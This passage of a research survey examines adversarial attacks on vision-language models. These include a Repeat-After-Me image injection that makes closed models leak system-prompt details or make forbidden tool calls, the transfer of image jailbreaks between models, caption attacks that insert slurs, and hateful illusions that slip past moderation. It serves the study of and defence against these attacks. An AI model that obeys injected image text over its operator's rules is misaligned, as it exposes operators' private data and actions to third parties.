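| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The newest attack differs from all the others in the last column because computed pixel changes rarely transfer to models whose weights the attacker lacks. Chen and colleagues also list three attacks from other researchers that meet the first three requirements. Those attacks had worked on closed models in their original tests but did badly or failed completely in the new ones.

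Some of the grades are debatable. Bailey and colleagues used instructions unrelated to the picture, so their attack should fail the first requirement, read literally. Zhang and colleagues' attack fails the third because its slants have no fixed wording, even though a political slant is something the attacker chose. The third requirement excludes changes of style, and therefore propaganda. That makes sense for a study of agents that call tools, but treating the four requirements as a general test of which attacks matter would be a mistake.

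### Results on closed models

Chen and colleagues' Repeat-After-Me attack adds a line of readable text to the picture. Earlier attacks of this kind described a task and tried to get the model to do it instead of the user's. This one tells the model which words to begin its answer with. The model can then answer the user's question as well, so the two instructions conflict less. If the attacker wants information they don't have, the line gives only the start of a sentence, which the model tends to complete.

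An automated search then improves the wording. One language model proposes 32 versions of the line, the target model responds to each, and a second language model scores the responses. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round, and the search runs for up to 50 rounds.

The researchers used 100 scanned documents, each with an ordinary question about its contents. In one test, described earlier, the attack had to extract private details from the system prompt. In the other, it had to make the model call a particular tool with exactly the right arguments, although the system prompt allowed the tool only if the user's request required it. The table covers three closed models current in spring 2026 and compares the attack with plain written instructions modelled on earlier work.

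| Model | Private detail, plain instructions | Private detail, Repeat-After-Me | Tool call, plain instructions | Tool call, Repeat-After-Me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 99% | 9% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 99% | 18% | 85% |

The new wording and the search contributed very different amounts on different models. For tool calls on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new wording raised success from 18% to 32% with a single try, and a collection of lines that had worked before raised it to 75%. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the wording and the collection together reached at most 6%, and almost all the success came from the search. Successful searches on Claude took a median of 17 rounds, or more than 500 queries.

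These rates measure how often a search of up to 1,600 queries found a picture that worked, which isn't a direct measure of how often a finished picture works on an honest user, who shows it to the model once. The two rates can differ when the model's answers involve chance. If every version of the line had a 0.05% chance of working on each try, a search of 1,600 tries would find a "success" 55% of the time, but the picture it found would almost never work again.

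The earlier test with different pictures and questions showed that the pictures in this study were much better than that. The tool-call rates in that test, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are the better estimates for an attacker who can query the model but doesn't know what the user will ask.

Chen and colleagues put the picture in the user's turn, as happens when someone uploads a file. They didn't test pictures returned by a tool call, which is how an agent may receive one when it opens a web page. They suspect the attack would work less well in that case, since developers train models to give tool results less authority than users. Their main results therefore apply better to an honest user who uploads someone else's picture than to an agent browsing by itself.

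A leaked detail helps the attacker only if they receive the model's output, as in a shared Discord channel, or if the model sends the data out, as with the email command in *Image Hijacks*. A tool call can do damage even if the attacker receives nothing.

In both tests, the output was wrong because it broke the operator's rule in the system prompt, which said to keep certain details private and not to use the tool. Neither test asked for harmful prose, and the developer's safety training against abuse or weapons instructions played no direct part. A model might obey a stranger's text by making a tool call whose name and arguments look harmless, and still refuse to write something obviously vile. The 47% to 99% success rates are strong evidence that a third party's picture could make these models break an operator's rules, but they don't measure how often such a picture would make a model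 show abuse or dangerous instructions to someone who had only asked about a document.

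## How much must the attacker know about the model?

Some attackers have the target model's weights and can also query it, some can only query it, and others have no contact with it before the attack. Chen and colleagues' attacker was of the second kind, without the weights of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 but able to send either model up to 1,600 queries while preparing a picture.

### Levels of access

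| Access | What the attacker can do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Calculate how every pixel affects the answer | Anyone, if the service runs a published model; otherwise the developer's staff or a thief |
| Image encoder only | Calculate how every pixel affects the encoder's summary of the picture | Anyone, if the developer took the encoder from a public source |
| Scores | See how likely the model was to choose each token | Customers of an API that returns these probabilities |
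| Answers only | Try a picture, read the answer and adjust the picture | Any customer |
| No contact before the attack | Prepare the picture on other models | Someone who doesn't know which assistant will see their poster, or who fears that test queries would give them away |

Full access is common when a company builds its service on a published model, because anyone who finds out which model it uses can download the same weights. If the company has trained the model further on its own data, the downloaded weights will be similar to the target's but not identical.

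Full access to the model helps a third party more than a malicious user, who can run the model privately and rarely needs an image to attack it. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that such a user can insert text anywhere in the conversation, including at the start of the model's answer, which chat services normally prevent.

Scores help because an attacker can see partial progress. If a change to the picture lowers the chance of a refusal from 99.9% to 99%, an attacker with scores can see the improvement and build on it. An attacker who sees only answers will probably get a refusal both before and after the change. Chen and colleagues partly made up for the lack of scores by having a second language model grade the answers.

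### How a transfer attack works

An attacker without the target's weights can compute a picture on other models and then try it on the target. Suppose they want answer yₙ to request tₙ, for a list of requests. They search for the picture i with the smallest value of

L(i) = −Σₘ Σₙ log Pₘ(yₙ | tₙ, i)

The sums run over the stand-in models m and the requests n. L is small only if every stand-in is likely to give every answer the attacker wants. With a single stand-in, the search may exploit a quirk of that model. The attacker hopes a picture that works on several models exploits something they share with the target.

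### The failures of 2024

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between VLMs, using more than 40 open models. The attacks aimed for "harmful-yet-helpful" answers, meaning harmful answers that would be useful to someone with bad intentions. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus scored the answers.

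They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each picture jailbroke the model they had computed it on, usually in fewer than 500 rounds of adjustment. It failed on all the other models, even those that shared an image encoder or a language model with the first. The researchers then computed pictures on groups of eight models at once. These pictures jailbroke all eight models but none outside the group.

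Transfer appeared only between near-identical models:

- **Extra training data:** the models started from the same weights, but some trained on additional data. The attack raised their scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model.
- **Longer training:** the researchers attacked a model after one pass through its training data. After three passes, the same model scored about 40% with the picture, compared with about 30% without an attack.
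- **Many close relatives:** pictures computed on eight close relatives of the target worked almost as well as a direct attack. The exception was a target whose developers had trained the projector in a separate first stage.

These conditions are narrow, but a company that retrains a published model may meet them. The attacker has the original and could retrain it several times to make more related models. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test this against a real service, and the result for longer training suggests extensive retraining would weaken the attack.

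Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed a report by Niu and colleagues, earlier in 2024, that attacks transferred between open models. Niu and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it didn't begin with one of a list of refusal phrases, so even nonsense counted. They also didn't report how often requests succeeded without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues typed the request from one of the published examples into the same target model without any picture, they got almost the same harmful answer.

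### Why a picture might not carry over

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search has too many pictures to choose from. By their rough count, there are about 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens but about 10^2,000,000 possible pictures of the size they used. The search can therefore find a picture that works on eight models at once without exploiting any weakness that a ninth shares.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer another explanation. They start with a simplified model whose output for an input x is

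f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the model's internal representation of the input, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of weights. Suppose a second model gives the same output for every input but stores its representations in a rotated form. An attacker who changes x changes both outputs equally, so the attack transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the internal representation, the outputs change by different amounts:

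First model: w · δ

Second model: w · (Qδ)

If the rotation Q is random and δ is the most effective change of its size against the first model, then the effect of δ on the second model averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times its effect on the first. With H = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the true input of a VLM's language model, and that a picture acts more like a change to the language model's internal representation. Each VLM's projector converts pictures in its own way. To test their argument, they computed strings of text on two VLMs from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, then tried the strings on 14 others. The strings' success rates on those 14 models ranged from 0% to 100%, so text sometimes transferred where pictures had not.

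They also changed the projector's output directly instead of changing the pixels. These changes did transfer, which suggests that the obstacle to transfer lies between the pixels and the language model. This isn't a practical attack, since someone who controls only the image can't directly edit the projector's output. The simplified proof is also a limited guide to real models, which differ from each other by more than a rotation.

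### Wrong descriptions do transfer

This explanation doesn't cover every kind of picture attack. It implies that attacks won't transfer between unrelated models, but several papers from 2026 report high success rates against closed models. The attacks in those papers aim to make the model describe a picture wrongly, which doesn't require it to answer a forbidden request.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, took pairs of unrelated photographs and altered one in each pair, by at most 16/255, until five open models represented it much as they represented the other. While searching for the alteration, they varied the picture's brightness and colour so that the result would depend less on the details of any one model. In a smaller test, leaving out this step lowered the average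 success rate from 85.5% to 67.5%.

In August 2026, five recent commercial models were each tested on 1,000 pairs of images, each pair consisting of an altered picture and another photograph. Every model got the same request for a short description of each image. GPT-4o then compared the model's two descriptions, and a similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success.

| Target | Better of two earlier attacks | New attack |
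|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These attacks probably transfer because image encoders trained on similar data learn similar representations of elephants. If the target's encoder represents the altered picture as it would a picture of an elephant, the language model describes an elephant. That description is harmless, so the attack doesn't have to overcome any safety training.

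Two other papers support the finding. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples in which the ordinary browser versions of three commercial chatbots described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

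The success rate depends heavily on how similar the descriptions have to be. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results with the threshold at 0.9, where its own attack succeeded on 3.3% to 15.0% of pictures, depending on the model. An older method, M-Attack, succeeded on 0.3% with GPT-5.4. Jia and colleagues measured 21.9% for M-Attack on the same model with the threshold at 0.5, though the two tests may differ in other ways too. An attacker who wants a model to overlook a weapon only needs it to get the main subject wrong, but making it misreport the total on an invoice requires more.

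As with Schlarmann and Hein's captions, getting a model to give any wrong description is easier than getting it to give a chosen one. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that M-Attack's average success rate on four open models was 14.1% when the description had to match a chosen picture and 42.6% when any wrong description counted. Knowing the attack and the model is not enough to predict the success rate, however. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the four models, the paper reports 3.5% for M-Attack with a chosen target, while Jia and colleagues report 56.9% for the same attack and model.

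Some claims involve another kind of mistake. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the attack succeeds if the model misjudges whether a picture and a caption match. The attacker alters both, so the results don't apply to an attacker who controls only the picture.

### An attacker with only the encoder

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, from August 2026, also describes an attack meant to produce wrong descriptions, but here the attacker has the target's own image encoder. The attack takes little compute because the encoder is a small part of the model. The researchers moved the encoder's summary of a picture either towards that of a chosen picture or as far as possible from the original. A small language model judged whether the resulting descriptions matched.

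| Model | Encoder's share of the model | Chosen description, budget 0.05 | Chosen description, budget 0.20 | Any wrong description, budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The budgets are about 13/255 and exactly 51/255. The last column would be easier to interpret with a control, since a model may describe the same unaltered picture in two ways that a small judge labels as different.

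The paper argues that an attacker could reuse such a picture against any system with the same encoder. It gives the example of Qwen, whose 72-billion-parameter version has the same encoder as the 3-billion version, so an attacker could prepare the picture on the smaller one. This is plausible, but the researchers measured the rates in the table on models whose own encoders they had used to prepare the pictures. A different projector and language model might process the encoder's output differently.

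More access to the model didn't produce a higher success rate in this comparison. The attack that used Qwen2.5-VL-3B's own encoder and a budget of 51/255 produced the chosen description 25.0% of the time. Jia and colleagues reached 82.1% on the 7-billion-parameter version without its encoder and with a budget of only 16/255. Their search was longer and more elaborate, and their judge may have been more lenient. A well-informed attacker's low success rate may therefore reflect only a weak method.

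### A refusal that loosened on other models

Schaeffer and colleagues were trying to overcome refusals, so wrong descriptions don't contradict their findings. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) challenge those findings more directly in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They computed one picture on one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and used it with many harmful requests on other models.

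Their method restricts the search, much as Schaeffer and colleagues suggested. It rotates, resizes and moves the picture during the computation and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards answers with roughly the right meaning, so the stand-in doesn't have to produce an exact sentence. The picture ends up with visible shapes that look like writing, although no person could read a request in them. Cui and colleagues think these shapes transfer because most VLMs learn to recognise text.

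The attack also changes the typed request, so the picture doesn't cause the whole effect. The next table separates the effects of the picture and the changed text on AdvBench requests.

| Target | Plain request | Changed wording, no picture | Changed wording and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
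| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| Average | 6.3% | 26.0% | 57.6% |

The picture added about 32 percentage points on average, but almost nothing on LLaVA, where the wording alone was enough. Without the restrictions on the search, the average fell to 29.9%, only about 4 points above the wording alone. This supports the 2024 result that unrestricted pictures transfer poorly.

The evidence on commercial models is much weaker. The average success rate rose from 20.0% for plain requests to 32.3% with the attack. These percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, so the picture and changed wording together added about five to seven successes per model. The three targets were small models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and the researchers left out the most harmful requests. The comparison does not include the changed wording without the picture,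 so the wording might explain the entire gain.

### How much of the disagreement remains?

| Attack | Goal | Picture | Models used to prepare it | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Useful answers to harmful requests | Optimised noise | One to eight open VLMs | Little or no transfer, except to close relatives |
| Cui and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Optimised, with text-like shapes | One open VLM | 52.2% on five open models, against 6.0% for plain requests |
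| FigStep, tested by Cui and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | Readable writing | None | 66.5% on five open models, against 40.6% for plain requests |
| Jia and colleagues | A chosen wrong description | Faint optimised noise | Five open models | 66.7% on five commercial models |
| Earlier attacks, retested by Chen and colleagues | Private data or an exact tool command | Optimised noise | Known models | 0% |

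Most of the disagreement disappears once the attacks are separated by goal. Faint noise can make a model unfamiliar to the attacker describe the wrong thing, but there is only weak evidence that it can make such a model comply with a harmful request or produce an exact string. Bailey and colleagues computed pictures on two models, but their non-jailbreak attacks did not transfer. AttackVLM, a 2023 attack, is probably not an exception, although Schaeffer and colleagues list it as producing a "target output" on other models. Its target text came from a collection of captioned photographs, so it seems to belong with the attacks that cause wrong descriptions.

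The two studies disagree about refusals: Cui and colleagues' picture transferred between unrelated open models, while Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures didn't. The restrictions on the search seem to explain most of the difference, but the studies also used different models and judges, and nobody has tested Cui and colleagues' method on Schaeffer and colleagues' 40 models.

FigStep, which puts the request in the picture as text, needs no computation on any model. On SafeBench, another list of harmful requests, its average score was only 4.5 points below that of Cui and colleagues' picture, and it did better on two of the five models. The attacker needs a new picture for every request, but this hardly matters to a malicious user with only one request.

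Schaeffer and colleagues contrasted their failures with text jailbreaks, which had transferred to the leading closed models of 2023. That contrast has since weakened. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), the earlier text attacks by other researchers never succeeded against GPT-5, and the best new attack succeeded on 18.7% of requests. A malicious user seeking forbidden answers from a closed model would probably gain more from being allowed to send it many test queries than from having the weights of a different model.

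## What part does a human viewer play?

A human viewer is anyone who sees the input picture or the output, whether or not they operate the model. The attacker's access to the model determines what they can compute, but a picture supplied by a third party may also have to get past human viewers. A viewer may notice that someone has tampered with a picture, read a message that the model missed, or find an insult in the combination of a picture and a sentence that are harmless separately.

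### The viewer as inspector

An honest user who spots the tampering can decide not to use the picture. Let N be the chance that the user notices and stops, and S the chance that the attack works on the model if they don't. The attack then succeeds with probability

(1 − N) × S

A larger pixel budget usually raises both S and N, so a third party must trade one against the other. A malicious user made the picture and has no wish to stop, so N is zero and a budget only restricts the attack. This explains many of the budgets researchers have chosen, though not all.

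| Attack | Who uses the model | Pixel budget |
|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and Hein, forced captions | Honest user | 1/255 and 4/255 |
| Schlarmann and Hein, delayed effect | Honest user | 8/255 |
| *VisInject* | Honest user | 16/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Honest user | 32/255 |
| Bailey and colleagues | Honest user, except in the jailbreak | 2/255 to 32/255, and none |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Honest user | None |
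| Qi and colleagues | Malicious user | 16/255, 32/255, 64/255 and none |
| Kim and colleagues | Malicious user, in the tests | Mainly 32/255 |
| Carlini and colleagues | Nobody in particular | None |

The smallest of these budgets, 1/255, is also the smallest change that an ordinary picture file can store.

In their 2023 paper, Schlarmann and Hein compared their budgets with those of other researchers. They considered the large budgets of Qi and colleagues and the unlimited changes of Carlini and colleagues suitable for malicious users. But they objected to the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues because it targets honest users, who would notice its unlimited changes.

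Limiting how much a picture may be changed doesn't always weaken a malicious user's attack much. In Qi and colleagues' tests on MiniGPT-4 with sentence openings chosen to provoke abuse, 67.2% of the continuations were toxic at a limit of 64/255 and 66.0% with no limit. For requests about violence and crime, the picture made at 32/255 was the most effective, with a success rate of 87.3%. A looser limit allows every picture that a tighter one does, so the best available picture can't get worse, but the search may not find it. The unlimited search also started from random noise instead of a photograph of a panda. All the searches aimed for hateful sentences, not compliance with requests.

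A third-party attacker can use the formula to judge whether a larger budget justifies the greater risk of being noticed. Success with Schlarmann and Hein's false vaccine report rose from 4.0% at 1/255 to 83.8% at 4/255. Even if nobody notices the smaller change, the larger one is better for the attacker unless more than 95% of users notice it and stop. This assumes that noticing is unrelated to whether the attack works, and that each user can stop only their own copy. If a website instead removes a picture as soon as someone reports it, and one viewer in a hundred does, the picture will reach only about 100 people on average.

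### Does a small change go unnoticed?

Schlarmann and Hein write that users wouldn't notice their changes to images, and they point to example pictures. That is plausible for changes of 1/255, but a few examples can't establish how often people notice.

A pixel budget limits the size of each change but not the pattern of changes, which strongly affects what a person notices. Adding 16 to every colour value uses a budget of 16/255 and makes a picture slightly brighter. Adding 16 to some pixels and subtracting 16 from their neighbours uses the same budget, but could put visible grain in a clear sky. The same grain might be invisible in a photograph of gravel.

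People can also see a change without suspecting an attack. They rarely have the original to compare, and they may blame a grainy picture on a bad camera. The line of readable text in *Repeat-After-Me* could look like part of the document. A realistic test would therefore show people altered and unaltered pictures at normal size, without telling them what to look for. If 12% of viewers distrusted the altered pictures and 7% distrusted the others, the alteration would have raised distrust by only 5 percentage points.

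A viewer who can't see an attack in the picture can sometimes detect it from the model's answer. In one of Schlarmann and Hein's examples, a change of at most 1/255 made OpenFlamingo describe a line of elephants as a kitten. Any sighted user could tell that something was wrong without examining the pixels. An attacker who wants to fool a sighted user therefore needs an answer that fits the visible picture, as the slanted answers and delayed recommendations described earlier often do.

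"Stealth" can also mean evading software rather than human viewers. *The Great Contradiction Showdown* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for getting past a program that compares the randomness of pixels in different parts of a picture.

### Viewers who never look

Some systems process images before anyone has looked at them. A social media company may caption uploads automatically to make them searchable, and an agent may read screenshots while its user is away. The attacker then doesn't have to keep the pixel changes subtle enough to pass a human check, although visitors to the same web page might still notice them and complain.

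Blind users who rely on captions can't inspect the picture themselves. Carlini and colleagues mention descriptions for blind users as a benefit of VLMs. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) lists tools for visually impaired people among the systems that an attack on captions could affect.

Parekh's attack adds a computed pattern to a few small squares, in the same places in every picture. The attacker needs the weights of the captioning model, BLIP, which was released in 2022 and is openly available. Parekh used 20 photographs to compute the pattern for each target word and tested it on 50 others. The next table shows how often, on average, the attack made BLIP produce the target word.

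| Chosen word | 3 squares | 5 squares | 7 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (11 words) | 46% | 83% | 94% |
| Offensive (11 words) | 45% | 86% | 93% |
| Offensive slang (6 terms) | 34% | 76% | 95% |

These averages come from the paper's results for individual words. The averages printed in the paper are mostly higher, such as 61% instead of 45% for offensive words with three squares, and its headline range for seven squares is 94–96%. Seven squares cover about 1.2% of the picture. (The paper counts 577 squares, but a picture of the size it used has 24 × 24 = 576. The extra one is probably a summary token that the encoder adds.)

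Parekh limits the number of squares to keep the changes imperceptible, but gives no figure for how strongly each square may change. The earlier attack that *CaptionFool* adapts sets no limit on that strength and produces visibly noisy squares. A sighted person would probably see them but might assume the file was damaged. A second version of the attack spreads the changes over the picture to look more natural, but it must alter 20% to 35% of the pixels.

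The visibility of the squares makes no difference to a blind user. A slur in the caption would hurt or alarm them immediately. They might not suspect a false but ordinary caption, because they can check it only against the surrounding text or by asking someone. The paper didn't test the attack with blind users or any other viewers.

The paper also didn't test the claim that slang gets the captions past moderation filters. Parekh chose terms that people use to avoid such filters and showed that BLIP would produce them, but didn't run the captions through a filter.

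### The viewer as reader of what the model misses

Unlike the attackers described so far, who wanted the model to respond to something people would overlook, some want people to see something the model overlooks. In a hateful illusion, for example, the light and dark areas of an ordinary scene, such as a forest, also form a slur or a hate symbol. The message often becomes clearer when the viewer steps back or shrinks the picture.

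*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether automatic moderation can detect these pictures. The attacker wants to spread hate in online communities and must get the pictures past the moderation system. That system only outputs a verdict on each picture, so the harm comes from the picture itself.

The researchers collected 23 slurs, 39 pictures of hate symbols, and 30 descriptions of harmless scenes. They used an image generator to combine each slur and symbol with every scene, producing 1,860 pictures. Three members of the research team then looked for the slurs and symbols, first in the original pictures and then in blurred or shrunken versions of those where they had found nothing. They decided each case by majority vote.

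| Hidden message | Seen immediately | Seen only with help | Not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slur | 248 pictures | 356 | 86 |
| Symbol | 783 pictures | 184 | 203 |

The annotators found messages in 1,571 of the pictures (84.5%) and agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.783). Ordinary viewers would probably find fewer, because the annotators were looking for messages from a known list. But some messages could be easier to see in a feed that shows pictures as thumbnails.

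Qu and colleagues tested six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs on these 1,571 pictures and on pictures that showed the same messages openly. The table lists some of these models and the share of pictures each one flagged.

| Model | Open slur | Open symbol | Hidden slur | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, an open classifier | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
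| Google SafeSearch | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI's Omni classifier | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

The results for hidden messages would be misleading without those for open messages. Omni and SafeSearch missed most messages even when nothing concealed them, so their low scores on illusions are weak evidence of the effect of concealment. GPT-4o's results are much clearer evidence, because it recognised every open message and almost none of the hidden ones.

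Instructing the VLMs to ignore fine details and look for the main pattern didn't help much. One model, LLaVA-Next, rose to 10.2% on slurs, but the other eight did worse than they had with simple yes-or-no questions.

When Qu and colleagues asked models to name the pattern hidden in a picture, GPT-4o succeeded on 5.6% of slurs and 7.4% of harmless digits, and no model named more than 9.5% of the digits. The models failed on harmless patterns too, so reluctance to call a picture hateful doesn't fully explain their failures. The newest models in the study were GPT-4o and Gemini 2, so current models may do better.

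Q16, the best classifier in the study, flagged 23.4% of the slurs that annotators had seen immediately and 19.1% of the fainter ones. An attacker could therefore choose the pictures that people read most easily and still get most of them past Q16.

### Recovering the hidden message

Blurring a picture removes details that distract from the larger pattern. When Qu and colleagues blurred the pictures and then increased their contrast, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. These rates cover only hateful pictures, so they don't measure false alarms on harmless ones.

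Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, took false alarms into account by including illusions with hidden digits. Their system makes seven views of each picture, such as a blurred one, one with stronger contrast and one that emphasises edges. It makes the same views of every message in a library of known slurs and symbols. For each message j, it then calculates

score(j) = a₁ × s₁(j) + a₂ × s₂(j) + … + a₇ × s₇(j)

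Here s₁(j) is the similarity between the picture and message j in the first view, and a₁ is the weight the system gives that view for this picture. The message with the highest score is the most likely one. A separate part of the system classifies the picture as harmful or not.

Chen and Soydaner's system caught 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones, which gives a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 93.2%. That average isn't comparable with Q16's 24.5%, because a classifier that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 50% even though it catches no hateful pictures. The 95.9% is closer to a fair comparison, but Chen and Soydaner trained their system on hateful illusions, whereas Q16 is a general classifier.

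Training seems to account for much of the improvement. A version that Chen and Soydaner trained on the original pictures alone reached 79.5%, while simple filters without training reached at most about 60%. Qu and colleagues had blamed image encoders for focusing on the surface scene and missing the hidden message. The 79.5% result suggests that an encoder's output contains traces of the message that a system can learn to use.

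Another test gave a small VLM, Qwen2-VL-2B, 112 pictures with hidden words or objects. The model answered correctly on 17.0% of the original pictures and on 98.2% with the help of other views. But an answer counted as correct if any view produced it, so the second condition allowed several attempts per picture.

The system needs a library of known messages, and Chen and Soydaner report that it does worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. An attacker could exploit this with a new symbol if the intended viewers already know what it means.

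Human viewers make mistakes too. On a set of pictures with hidden items of clothing, people identified 74.6% of the items, while the new system identified 85.5%. A threat model that assumes viewers will always see the hidden message therefore overstates how effective the attack is.

### The viewer who combines the parts

Sometimes the viewer and the model can both see everything, but the harm depends on a connection between two parts. For example, neither a photograph of a care home nor a road sign that reads "Dead end" is offensive on its own, but putting the sign in front of the home makes a cruel joke about the residents.

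*Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested image generators on combinations of this kind. "Pragmatic" refers to meaning that depends on context. GPT-4 wrote requests for a scene containing a sign with particular words. The researchers removed requests in which either the scene or the words were harmful alone, then kept the strongest 10% of the rest. The final 1,400 requests covered hate speech, physical harm, fraud and pornography.

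The share of harmful pictures ranged from 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion to 69.1% for OpenDalle, both open models. For DALL·E 3, 68.2% of the pictures that passed OpenAI's filters were harmful. Since 76.9% passed, about 52% of all requests produced a harmful picture. The requests were selected for their strength, so these rates don't show how often ordinary requests produce harmful pictures.

Safe Latent Diffusion's low rate may reflect its poor spelling rather than an ability to detect harmful content. It rendered only 3.3% of the text fragments correctly, compared with 50.4% for DALL·E 3, and viewers can't combine a picture with words they can't read. The spelling doesn't have to be perfect, though, because people can often read misspelled words. Liu and colleagues found that generators with better spelling tended to produce more harmful pictures, so this problem may grow as generators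 improve.

The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and checked it against human labels on 482 pictures. It agreed on 72.9% of the harmful pictures and 75.7% of the harmless ones. If those rates applied to every generator, and p were the true share of harmful pictures, the measured share would be

0.729 × p + 0.243 × (1 − p)

Even with p = 0, this gives 24.3%, far above the 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion. The judge's error rate must therefore differ between generators, so a single formula can't correct the results. The large differences are probably real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

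Filters did little better than accepting everything, and sometimes did worse. Liu and colleagues tested text filters on 7,000 requests, a fifth of them harmful, so a filter that let everything through would be right 80% of the time. On hate speech, OpenAI's moderation tool was right 80.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 72.8% of the time. On finished pictures in the hate category, Q16 was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 59.9% for accepting everything.

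Liu and colleagues think these filters probably fail because each was designed for a single medium. But the text filters received a description of the scene as well as the words on the sign, and the image classifiers received the complete picture, so both apparently failed to connect the words with the scene.

The study didn't test VLMs as attackers' tools, but a VLM could supply the text for such a combination. A malicious user might upload an innocent photograph and ask for a short slogan for it. A filter that checks only the slogan wouldn't flag it, even though the pairing could harm the person in the photograph.

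### Writing the viewer into a threat model

For hateful illusions and harmful combinations, the harm criterion has to include the picture as well as the output:

H(i, y, v)

The variable v represents the viewer and what they know. In a hateful illusion, the harm comes from the image i, and the viewer may never see the model's output y. A blind user never sees i, so the harm comes from y.

A threat model should also state when the viewer sees each part and what they can still stop at that point. The entries below are examples and will vary by product.

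| Viewer | What they see | When | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user with someone else's picture | The altered picture and the answer, but not the original | The picture before the model runs, the answer afterwards | The upload, or their own use of the answer |
| Blind user of a captioning service | The caption | After the model runs | Their own use of the caption |
| Owner of an unattended agent | Perhaps only a record of its actions | After the agent has acted | Later actions, but not an email already sent |
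| Member of an online community | The published picture and any text | After automatic moderation | Further spread, by reporting it |
| Human moderator | The picture and text together, if the software shows both | Before or after publication | Publication, or further spread |
| Malicious user | Everything they submit and receive | Throughout | Anything, but they want it to continue |

"Imperceptible" means little unless a paper specifies one of these viewers. The relevant evidence also depends on what the viewer gets to see. If an agent asks its owner to approve an email before sending it, the owner may see the email but not the web page that prompted it. An attacker can then change the page as visibly as they like, but the email has to look like one the owner would send.

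## What part does an image generator play?

The emails, captions and answers in these examples are all text. With an image generator, the harmful output can be a picture too. An attacker can also use a generator to make the picture that the VLM will read.

| Position of the generator | Formula | Who chooses the generator | Where to look for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the VLM | i = G(p), then y = M(s, h, t, i) | The attacker | The text y |
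| After the VLM | y = M(s, h, t, i), then z = G(y) | The operator | The picture z |
| In one system with the VLM | z = M(s, h, t, i) | The operator | The picture z |

Here p is the attacker's description of the picture they want, and M in the last row is a system that both reads and generates images.

Such a system may still contain two models. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, distinguish systems that connect a language model to a separate generator from those in which a single network does both jobs. Users of a chat service usually can't tell which kind they are using. The difference matters to the operator because a two-model system may produce a written description that a filter can check before anything is drawn, while a single network may not.

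### A tool for making the attacker's pictures

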